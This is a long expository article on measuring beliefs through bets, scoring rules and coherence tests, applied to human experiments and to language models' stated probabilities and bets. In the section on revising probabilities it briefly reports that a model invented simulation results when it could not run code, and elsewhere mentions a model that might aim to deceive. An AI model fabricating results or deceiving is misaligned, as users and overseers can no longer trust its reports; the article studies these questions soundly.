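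Smaller stakes reduce the effect of risk aversion. If the bet is for $1 instead of $100, the risk-averse agent's threshold falls from 71% to 50.1%. Another remedy is to offer a choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 if a spinner lands on red. Both options pay $100 or nothing, so the agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice. The observer adjusts the size of the red area until the agent is indifferent between the two options. The red share of the spinner then equals the agent's probability for the event.

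The spinner method still assumes that $100 is worth the same whether or not the event happens. A farmer might think a drought is 25% likely and value a dollar three times as much in a drought as in a normal year. The farmer would then give equal weight to a dollar paid only in a drought (0.25 × 3 = 0.75) and a dollar paid only in a normal year (0.75 × 1 = 0.75), and so would bet like someone who thinks a drought is 50% likely and values money equally in both cases.

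In *State-dependent utilities* (2016), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show that different probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences equally well, depending on which acts the observer treats as constant in value. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if candidate A wins an election and 150 yen if candidate B wins, and a trader is equally happy with a ticket that pays $1 if A wins or one that pays $1 if B wins. If the observer treats dollars as constant in value, she thinks the candidates are equally likely to win. But 100 yen will be worth $1 if A wins and only $0.67 if B wins, so she values a ticket that pays 100 yen if A wins one and a half times as much as one that pays 100 yen if B wins. If the observer treats yen as constant in value, her probability for A is 60%. Her preferences are the same in both descriptions, and Savage's axioms allow either.

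Schervish and colleagues prove that an observer could recover a unique utility from choices among hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. The farmer might have to choose between a drought with $300 and a normal year with $100. Nobody can offer that choice, so the observer would have to rely on what the farmer says they would choose.

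A person's existing interests can distort their bets in the same way. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that utilities can affect a reported probability through these interests as well as through the payments for reporting it. Suppose an executive will have $400 if a drug trial succeeds and $100 if it fails, and values money at its square root. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a failure. If she believes success is 60% likely, her tiny bets will imply a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2), or 43%. Keeping the bets small doesn't remove the distortion, because it comes from the money she already stands to gain or lose from the trial.

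### Paying for a report turns it into a bet

Researchers often skip the bets and pay people for their stated probabilities. A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which someone who wants to maximize their expected payment does best by reporting their actual probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the report and the outcome. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a version that pays a person who reports x

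- 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens, and
- 1 − x² dollars if it does not.

For someone who believes the event has probability p, the expected payment works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and the loss is zero when x = p. For a belief of 60%, the payments are:

| Report | Paid if the event happens | Paid if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
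| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 60% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.76 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.67 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.60 |

Choosing a row means choosing a bet. Someone who moves their report from 60% to 61% gains about 0.8 cents if the event happens and loses about 1.2 cents if it doesn't, so the move is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1.2 / (0.8 + 1.2), or 60%. Each further step up is another small bet with a slightly higher threshold, and the report is the point where the person stops accepting these bets.

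Research on scoring rules does not use Smets's vocabulary, but in his terms, paying an agent for accuracy makes it report at the pignistic level. An agent with a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.8 would report its betting probability of 0.6, and paying it for accuracy could never get it to report 0.4.

Since the report is a bet, attitudes to risk affect it too. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy that under quadratic scoring rules, which include the Brier score, risk-averse agents report probabilities closer to uniform and risk-seeking agents report probabilities further from it. With the payments above, someone who values money at its square root would report about 57.5% for a belief of 60%, and 83% for a belief of 90%. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) addresses this by paying participants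 in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A better report raises the chance of winning but not the size of the prize, so anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning does best to report honestly.

### How consistent people are

Economists have used these payments to test whether people act on the beliefs they state. Participants play a game and also state how likely their opponent is to make each move. The researchers count how often a participant's move was the best response, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

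In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 students played a two-option game 60 times, each against the same opponent. One player in each pair earned 6 points for Green and 3 for Red if the opponent chose Green, and 3 for Green and 5 for Red if the opponent chose Red. Green was the best response whenever that player thought the opponent was more than 40% likely to choose Green. Almost 75% of all the students' moves were best responses to the beliefs they had written down just before.

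Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, used 14 unrepeated games with three options per player. Wolff and Folli report that participants in that study chose the best response to their stated beliefs 52% of the time, or 59% when they stated their beliefs before acting. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found a rate of 67.2% in ten games of the same size.

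*Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, an earlier version by Rey-Biel (2005), suggests why the results differ. Its games had single-digit payoffs that always added up to the same total, and participants estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each move rather than the probability of each move. The rate ranged from 84% down to 48% across games and was lowest in the two that players could not simplify by ruling out obviously bad moves.

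The raw rates are hard to compare, because a player who chooses at random picks the best response half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four. The last column below corrects for this by rescaling each rate so that chance is 0% and perfect consistency is 100%.

| Study | Options | Best responses | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | almost 75% | 50% | about 50% |
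| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

People are therefore far from fully consistent, even when money is at stake and the rules are simple. Risk aversion could explain some of the mismatches in the first three studies, but not in the last. Wolff and Folli's 55 participants chose one of four boxes and won €7 if an earlier participant had chosen a different one. With only one prize, the best choice is the box the earlier participant is least likely to have picked, whatever one's attitude to risk.

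Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker think their participants saw the games differently when stating beliefs than when choosing moves, because the stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking. More careful thought before acting does not seem to be enough to close the gap. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2019), Alempaki, Colman and colleagues first led participants through a structured deliberation, but only just over half of the participants' choices fitted their stated values and beliefs.

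Wolff and Folli propose that people hold a spread of possible probabilities and draw one at random each time they need it. Suppose someone estimating a team's chance of winning a football match draws 80% half the time and 40% the other half. If they state one draw and then use a fresh one to choose a side in an even-odds bet, their choice will fit their statement only half the time, although both come from the same spread. To test this, Wolff and Folli asked participants for their beliefs again after a seven-second pause with no new information, and the answers often changed.

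If this is right, a mismatch between a report and a choice is weak evidence for two separate levels of belief. A researcher would first have to show that the report disagrees with the choice more than it disagrees with a second report.

### What changes when the subject is a model

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that bets and scoring rules are ineffective for finding out what language models believe. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. An experimenter can instruct a model to maximize points, and the model may well comply, but inferring probabilities from its choices then requires assuming that it adopted this goal and had no competing aim, such as seeming cautious. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could describe models' behavior as quite limited. Models now take on coding contracts and other long tasks, which gives researchers much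 more behavior to study but doesn't establish that the models have a stake in the payoffs.

Models have one large advantage as subjects because each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that asking altered play in a repeated game, though only for the player who saw a strong asymmetry in the possible payoffs. Nyarko and Schotter looked for such an effect in their own game and found none. With a model, a researcher can ask for a probability in one conversation and offer the bet in another, so that neither answer influences the other.

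The researcher can also repeat both questions hundreds of times. The spread of the reports then shows how much inconsistency to expect from random variation alone, which is the baseline needed to test Wolff and Folli's explanation.

### Testing a finite set of choices

Savage's theorem requires the agent's preferences over every conceivable act, but an experiment yields only a finite list of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems made for finite data. It discusses results showing that a set of answers passes a certain test if and only if some probability function, some utility function, or both could have produced it. The tests can be run without knowing the correct answers, and a model that passes can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data.

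De Finetti's theorem covers stated probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% probability and no rain 50%, a bookmaker can sell it two tickets for a total of 55 cents, one that pays 50 cents if it rains and one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bookmaker is guaranteed a profit of 5 cents. The guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake, here the two 50-cent payouts, measures how incoherent the probabilities are.

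A result by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito is more useful for inferring beliefs from choices. In their setup, an agent divides a budget between claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world. Suppose a rain claim costs $0.40 and a dry claim costs $0.60, and the agent buys more rain claims than dry ones. If it is risk averse or risk neutral and values money equally in both states, it must think rain is at least 40% likely. If it thought rain was less likely than that, it would be overpaying for rain claims and taking on extra risk. If the rain claim instead costs $0.70 and the dry claim $0.30, and the agent buys more dry claims than rain ones, then by the same reasoning it must think rain is at most 70% likely.

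These two choices put the agent's implied probability of rain between 40% and 70%, however risk averse the agent is. Choices at more prices would narrow the range. If the agent had instead bought more rain claims than dry claims when rain cost $0.70, and more dry claims than rain claims when rain cost $0.40, its probability would have to be both at least 70% and at most 40%, so no single belief could explain its choices. Echenique and Saito's condition extends this check to any finite number of choices and states.

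Andrews knows of no study that has run this test on a language model. It would be a real improvement on single bets, but it has limits even when a model passes:

- The model may have absurd beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure of rain in the Sahara can pass.
- A reasonable agent may fail, for example because it prefers known risks to unknown ones. Tests that allow for this preference also exist.
- The probabilities depend on money having the same value in every state. Echenique and Saito have a version that drops this assumption, but then any probability can fit the choices, because the observer can compensate for a lower probability with a higher utility.

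The test also can't distinguish a Bayesian from an agent that follows Smets, unless the evidence or the list of possibilities changes between choices.

### Beliefs a model uses

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models, and suggest looking for them in the model's internal states. They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly, coherent across related sentences, and uniform across subjects. The model must also tend to use the representation when generating text, as an agent uses a belief.

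Use matters because a representation can track the truth without affecting anything, or can track something that merely coincides with the truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal states. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences, so the probes had not found a general marker of truth.

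Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing how the model's answers change. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true toward false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation to decide.

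This keeps Ramsey's idea that beliefs normally guide action, which the monk example does not refute, without defining belief by bets. It does not solve the problem of separating belief from preference. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, and that the two would behave quite differently. The fact that a model uses a representation to act also does not show which of Smets's levels the representation belongs to, because in his theory credal beliefs guide action too, through betting probabilities.

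### Claims that no event will settle

All the betting methods above assume that someone will eventually find out who won the bet, but for some claims this may never happen. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* cites the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which reports that the model gave itself a 15 to 20% probability of being conscious under a variety of prompts. MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 Claims 41% Odds It's a 'Moral Patient'* reports a figure of 41% from a later model's card, but for the different claim that the model's experiences or interests deserve moral consideration in their own right.

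A ticket that pays $100 if Claude is conscious is useless as a test, because nobody knows whether it should pay out. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious, or even on how to approach the question. Scoring rules and calibration have the same problem, since both compare reports with known outcomes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates probabilities of consciousness by weighing evidence, and it strongly favors consciousness in chickens and very strongly in humans. Those results are sensible, but the estimates can't be scored without a list of verified cases, and none exists.

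A bet on a substitute event measures a different belief. Suppose the ticket pays if a panel of experts declares in 2040 that Claude was conscious. A model might assign a 15% probability to Claude being conscious, and a probability of 70% to the panel saying yes if Claude is conscious and 20% if it isn't. Its probability for the panel's verdict is then 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 27.5%. To recover the 15%, an observer would need to know how much the model trusts the panel, and no bet can measure that either.

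Researchers can still check whether the model's answers are coherent, such as 15% for being conscious and 85% for not. They can also look at choices whose value depends on whether the model is conscious. Suppose a precaution sacrifices 1 unit of value but would prevent a harm of h units if the model is conscious. If p is the probability that the model is conscious, the precaution is worth taking when p × h is greater than 1. A model that takes it might assign a probability of 15% and estimate the harm at 10 units, or assign 1.5% and estimate the harm at 100. In an ordinary bet, the experimenter could distinguish these cases by changing the prize, but here nobody knows how large the harm would be.

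## Do stated probabilities behave like probabilities?

Researchers can check whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability function could have produced all of them, even when no event will settle the claims. Coherence matters when comparing these reports with choices, because a model can't act in line with all of its reports if they conflict.

### What coherence requires

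As long as the evidence stays the same, coherent reports follow a few rules:

- A claim and its negation sum to 1, and so do the possible answers to a question if exactly one of them is right.
- The parts add up to the whole. If a team has a 50% chance of winning and a 20% chance of drawing, it has a 70% chance of avoiding defeat.
- A claim is never more probable than something it implies. A film can't be more likely to score above 95% with critics than above 90%.
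- Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

When new evidence arrives, the revised probability should follow from the earlier ones by Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of diabetes, and a certain test result occurs in 60% of patients with diabetes and 20% of patients without it. After that result, the probability should be

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32, or about 56%.

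In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models broke the rules of probability, with biases like those in human judgment. Filbry, Melo and Gal point out in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that this work covered only toy settings with two events. Later experiments use forecasts and factual questions.

### Parts that don't add up

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied de Finetti's theorem to forecasts of stock returns. They showed a model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked about 14 events, made up of four ranges and their combinations, each in a separate conversation.

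In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. A bookmaker trading at these prices could buy a third of a $1 ticket on each part, sell a third of a $1 ticket on the whole, and make a guaranteed 1.1 cents. The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent, since raising each part and lowering the whole by 1.1 percentage points would make them add up.

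The average profit per dollar staked was 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15 models. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of its answers were identical across five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the incoherence.

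Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about future political, economic and technological events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in one.

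Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that persists from one conversation to the next. The first part is well supported. But a single conversation is an easy test that doesn't require a stable belief, because a model that has already written 60% for a claim can get the probability of its negation by subtraction.

Conflicts between a model's stated probabilities make it harder to compare those probabilities with its choices. A report and a bet from separate conversations can't influence each other, but two reports from separate conversations often conflict as well. Repeating the same question may not reveal these conflicts, since the model can give the same answer every time. To get a baseline for inconsistency, a researcher would also have to ask logically related questions.

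### Near-certainty about rival answers

Factual questions can produce much larger failures. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces CoherenceBench, a set of tests for whether a model's confidence behaves like a probability. In another version of the paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), they drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model, and after each answer asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. For each question, they averaged the stated confidence for answers with the same meaning, then added up the averages.

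At most one of the different answers can be right, so their stated probabilities should not add up to more than 1. On average, the total differed from 1 by 5.055. A total can be at most 1 too low, so most of this difference must come from totals far above 1. A model that gives six different answers across runs, each with a stated probability of nearly 100%, would be off by about 5.

The model may not be certain of all six answers at once, because it reasons separately in each run and rates the answer it has just produced. This fits Kumaran's finding that ratings track commitment. But a user sees only one run and cannot know that another would have given a different answer with the same confidence.

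Extreme confidence can also hide incoherence. One of the tests uses two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The probability of a correct answer should equal the probability of identifying the director times the probability of knowing the birthplace given the director. The model's stated confidence differed from this product by only 0.06 on average, but Matta and colleagues attribute the small gap to its habit of reporting nearly 100% confidence, since 1 × 1 = 1.

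Their most quoted figure is that models give lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. For stated confidence, the rate was 4.9%. The 31% might reflect incoherent beliefs, or agreement among samples might be a poor measure of belief.

A calibration test would not detect these problems. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 40% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities for three mutually exclusive answers add up to 120%.

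Matta and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for stating probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on material unlike the training data. A developer might therefore make a model's stated probabilities coherent without changing what drives its choices.

### Revising a probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used diabetes records to test how models revise probabilities. Their paper, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, is an earlier version of their study of betting and other behavior. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes. These likelihoods and the first probability determine, by Bayes'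 rule, what the second should be, as in the doctor's calculation above.

The mean squared difference between the predicted and actual second probabilities was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest error. The largest average difference given in the paper's abstract is 30%. The 50-point and 30% figures could both be right, because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

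Pal and colleagues asked the models for T or F and measured confidence from the token probabilities, because the models often refused to state a probability for a medical question. This may exaggerate the swings, since a model asked for a verdict can put nearly all its probability on the likelier letter. A small change in the model's estimate near 50% could then move the measured probability a long way.

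The gap could mean that the second probability was a bad revision or that the likelihoods were bad guesses. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than both the Bayesian calculation and the first probability. The likelihoods therefore contained useful information that these models didn't use in their direct answers.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found a different pattern. They treat a model as an information processing rule, a procedure that turns a starting distribution and some evidence into a revised distribution. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) traces this idea to a 1988 paper by Zellner, in which Bayes' rule is the optimal procedure, though that result depends on how one measures information. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team asked models for starting probabilities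 and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far each model's revised distribution was from the product.

Some ways of presenting the evidence led models to revise their probabilities almost as Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to produce a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' underlying probability estimates are wrong. If a model overstates how strongly a symptom points to a disease, applying Bayes' rule faithfully will carry the error into the diagnosis, and a more cautious revision may be more accurate even though it is incoherent.

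Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes and gave models the starting probabilities and everything else needed to calculate the answer. After a few experiments, the models were far from the correct probabilities without reasoning but close to them with it. On a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched the Bayesian answer when it could run code, but made up simulation results when it couldn't.

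The protein task mostly tests calculation, since the experimenters supplied the numbers. Twenty Questions comes closer to testing the model's own beliefs because the model supplied the likelihoods, such as the probability of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" for each animal. Reasoning helped in this game too, for all three models that Filbry and colleagues tried it on, and the best stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

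Models can revise their probabilities too little or too much when given new evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired forecasting questions with news articles and compared models' revisions with those of human forecasters. The models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, often revised in the right direction but by far too little. The comparison is rough, since the forecasters may have reacted to more than the one article. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models overreacted to new data. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested models on sequences of coin flips and found that poor starting probabilities caused most of the error, while the revisions were broadly sound.

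### Could incoherent reports be belief functions?

In Smets's theory, an agent's degrees of belief in a claim and its negation don't have to sum to 1. The experiments above don't account for this possibility, so applying his theory to their results is an outside interpretation.

Suppose an agent has a belief of 40% in a claim and a plausibility of 80%. The answers it gives will depend on which quantity it reports:

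| Quantity reported | Claim | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Betting probability | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Plausibility | 80% | 60% | 140% |

A model's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation would fit beliefs if they sum to less than 1, and plausibilities if they sum to more. But every possible sum fits some reading, so a single pair of answers is no evidence for the theory. If a model reports beliefs, its sums should never go above 1, and they should approach 1 as it learns more. Sums that fall on both sides of 1 for no apparent reason fit neither beliefs nor plausibilities.

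Questions about parts and wholes are a better test, because the belief in a whole must be at least the sum of the beliefs in its parts. The stock forecasts pass, with 40% and 38.33% for the parts and 81.67% for the whole. The extra 3.34 points could be mass on "a small fall or a small rise" that the model hasn't divided between the two. The other 11 answers in the set would also have to fit, and a remark about coffee should not change any of them.

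The near-certain ratings for rival answers in CoherenceBench could be plausibilities, since a model with no relevant information might rate every answer as fully possible. A researcher could check this by asking for the probability that the answer is wrong. A model reporting plausibilities would give nearly 100% again, while an overconfident model would give nearly 0%. Overconfidence seems far more likely, because the question asked for the probability of being correct.

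Beliefs and plausibilities still have to obey some of the rules of probability. Neither can be higher for a claim than for something it implies, and neither can differ between two descriptions of the same event. The models Filbry and colleagues tested often broke these rules too when asked in separate conversations, so their reports as a whole can't be probabilities, beliefs or plausibilities.

A defender of Smets could reply that the reports are betting probabilities formed on different lists of possibilities. The guard at the power plant gave 1/2 to one circuit state and 1/3 to an equivalent one for this reason, and nothing makes a model in a new conversation reuse an earlier list. This explanation could excuse almost any inconsistency, so it needs its own test. If it is right, the inconsistency should disappear when the model knows the relevant frequencies, because the model then has no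 uncommitted belief to divide.

Andrews and Sarkar found mixed results. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became more coherent when they told it how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they told it to count those frequencies itself. That drop looks more like trouble with the task than a change in the list of possibilities.

### Reporting ignorance as well as doubt

A model could report whether its evidence is evenly balanced or missing if it could answer with something other than a single percentage. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system for automated scientific research that asks a model about a hypothesis many times. The model can answer "uncertain" when the evidence conflicts, or "cannot comment" when it has no evidence. The system then turns the answers into a beta distribution, a spread over possible probabilities.

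For example, suppose one hypothesis gets 15 votes for and 15 against, while another gets one vote each way and 28 abstentions. If all probabilities are equally likely at the start, both hypotheses average 50%, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for the first and 22 for the second. The abstentions could also serve as a rough measure of uncommitted belief, although that interpretation comes from Smets's theory, not AutoDiscovery. A model that can abstain may still not do so when it lacks evidence.

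Other researchers calculate such quantities instead of asking models for them. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses masses like Smets's to detect errors in models that handle images and text. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses methods that represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one. These methods may detect ignorance well, but they don't show whether a model can report it. Researchers don't appear to have asked a language model for a belief and a plausibility, or for masses on sets of answers.

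### Known and unknown odds

Choices can show whether a model treats ignorance differently from an even chance. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. A person can bet on either color from either urn for the same prize. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments in which a median of 59% of people preferred the urn with known proportions.

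People who prefer the known urn for both colors can't be maximizing expected utility with ordinary probabilities, because their choices imply that black and white each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. Beliefs in Smets's sense can both be below 50%, but his betting probabilities must sum to 100%, so an agent that follows his rule has no preference between the urns, as with the two dice.

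*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a similar choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mix. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. The models, which included Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, were small by current standards.

So these models treat "evenly balanced" and "no information" differently when they choose, but that doesn't establish a separate level of belief. The prize was for drawing red, so a model that suspected the unknown urn held few red balls would also have avoided it. Offering the same bet on black would test this explanation. The models may also have learned from their training text that people prefer the known urn, since Ellsberg's problem is famous.

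No study seems to have directly tested Smets's two levels in a language model. To do so, a researcher would have to ask for beliefs in a form that lets the model express ignorance, offer bets on the same claims, and then introduce new evidence. The case of Peter, Paul and Mary could be used, as long as the researcher also asked for the model's belief masses before revealing the alibi.

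## Experiments in which models place bets

Andrews and Sarkar used Dutch books to measure incoherence, but the model only supplied the prices and an imaginary bookmaker placed all the bets. If a model places the bets itself, researchers can compare them with the probabilities it states.

*Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2022), an early study of betting by language models, tested BERT and three related models, which are small and score candidate answers instead of holding a conversation. These models could pick the outcome with the best expected gain only after training on bets with an identical structure. When the structure changed, their performance fell by more than 25% on average but stayed well above chance. Chat models can follow the rules of an unfamiliar bet from a description, so it now makes sense to ask whether their bets match their beliefs.

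### A bet on a fair coin

Pal and colleagues began with a bet where the right probability is obvious. The model has $100 and can bet on whether a fair coin will land heads. The market probability of heads is 0.25, so a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads costs 25 cents. The best bet depends on the utility function, which the prompt specifies.

With linear utility, the model should bet all $100 on heads. Each dollar buys four tickets, which pay $2 on average, so every extra dollar bet raises the expected total.

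With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the model should hold some money back. Let p be its probability of winning, q the price of a ticket and f the fraction of its money that it stakes. A win multiplies its money by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Its expected utility, up to a constant, is

p log[1 + f(1 − q)/q] + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when

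f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion. For the coin, it gives 0.25/0.75, or about $33 on heads. If p is below q, the model should bet on the other side, using that side's probability and price.

Solving the formula for p gives p = q + f(1 − q). A stake of $33 on heads implies a probability of 50%, and a stake of $10 implies 32.5%. A logarithmic bet can therefore reveal a single implied probability, while a linear bet reveals only whether the probability is above or below the price. This inference is valid only if the model has adopted the utility function in the prompt and done the arithmetic correctly.

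Pal and colleagues offered the coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75, with linear and logarithmic utility. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash staked exactly the right amount in all four cases. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small did so with linear utility but were off by $8 to $21 with logarithmic utility. Llama 3.1 8B always chose the right side but staked the wrong amount, and Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side twice.

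The three best models were exact despite a mistake in the prompt. One of its worked examples gives a bet of $13.30 on "No" for a probability of 15% and a market price of 25%. The formula gives (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4, or $40.

GPT-4o mini did much worse on a larger set of gambles than it did on the single coin. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested models on choices between a gamble and a sure option. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time when the gamble had the lower expected value. The newer GPT-5.2 did so only 2.6% of the time, and it took 99.2% of the gambles with the higher expected value. When the two options had equal expected value, GPT-5.2 took the gamble 28% of the time, which suggests a mild preference for the sure option.

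### Forecasts and bets on real events

For the main experiment, Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the seven models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 forecasters. The Metaculus probability served as the market price.

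Pal and colleagues measured each model's confidence in two ways. They asked it to analyze the question and state a probability, and they also asked it to answer only T or F and took its confidence from the token probabilities. In a different prompt, they then gave the model the price and $100 to bet, with either linear or logarithmic utility.

The researchers compared each bet with the best bet given the model's measured confidence. A bet of $30 on "No" is $50 away from a bet of $20 on "Yes", and the largest possible distance is $200. Under logarithmic utility, most models were further from their own best bets than they would have been if they had never bet or had bet as though every event had a 50% chance.

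The models also often bet against their measured confidence. The share of bets that matched it in direction did not exceed 79% for any model, utility function or measure of confidence, and was often below 50% for the GPT models. The correction for chance applied earlier to human players reduces 79% to 58%, about the same as for the people in Wolff and Folli's box game. But 79% was the best of many results, and the tasks are very different.

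### What a model can learn from the price

The prompts in the paper's appendices show that the models saw the market price only when they bet, not when they stated their confidence. The betting prompt also told them to form a fresh estimate. A model therefore had more information when it bet, and it would be foolish to ignore a price that combined the opinions of 100 forecasters.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) discusses an earlier comparison in which the best language-model forecaster was given market prices and had a Brier score of 0.109, where lower is better. The prices alone scored 0.096, so the forecaster would have scored better by repeating the prices it was given.

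How far could learning from the price explain the mismatches? Suppose a model states 60% without seeing the price, and the price turns out to be 80%. By Pal and colleagues' standard, it should bet on "No". But the best bet depends on what the model thinks the crowd knows:

| What the model does with the price | New probability | Best bet with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60% | $25 on No |
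| Averages it with its own estimate | 70% | $12.50 on No |
| Assumes the crowd knows everything it knows | 80% | nothing |
| Treats the crowd's evidence as independent of its own | 86% | $29 on Yes |

The last row assumes that the model and the crowd both started from even odds. The model's evidence favors the event by 3 to 2 and the crowd's by 4 to 1, so together they favor it by 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The model should then bet on "Yes", even though its earlier estimate of 60% was below the price.

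The third row seems closest to the truth for Metaculus questions, because the forecasters could read news that appeared after the models' training ended. A model that deferred to the market for this reason would see no reason to bet on either side. But the prompt required a bet, so the model's choice would be arbitrary and would match its earlier confidence about half the time. The prompt also discouraged this deference by describing the market as "inefficient".

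Learning from the price can't justify every mismatch. A model that states 90% and sees a price of 70% should not bet on "No" under any of the four rows. When the model and the crowd both start from even odds, combining their evidence reverses the bet only if the model's confidence is between 50% and the price. A researcher with the original data could check whether the mismatches cluster in that range.

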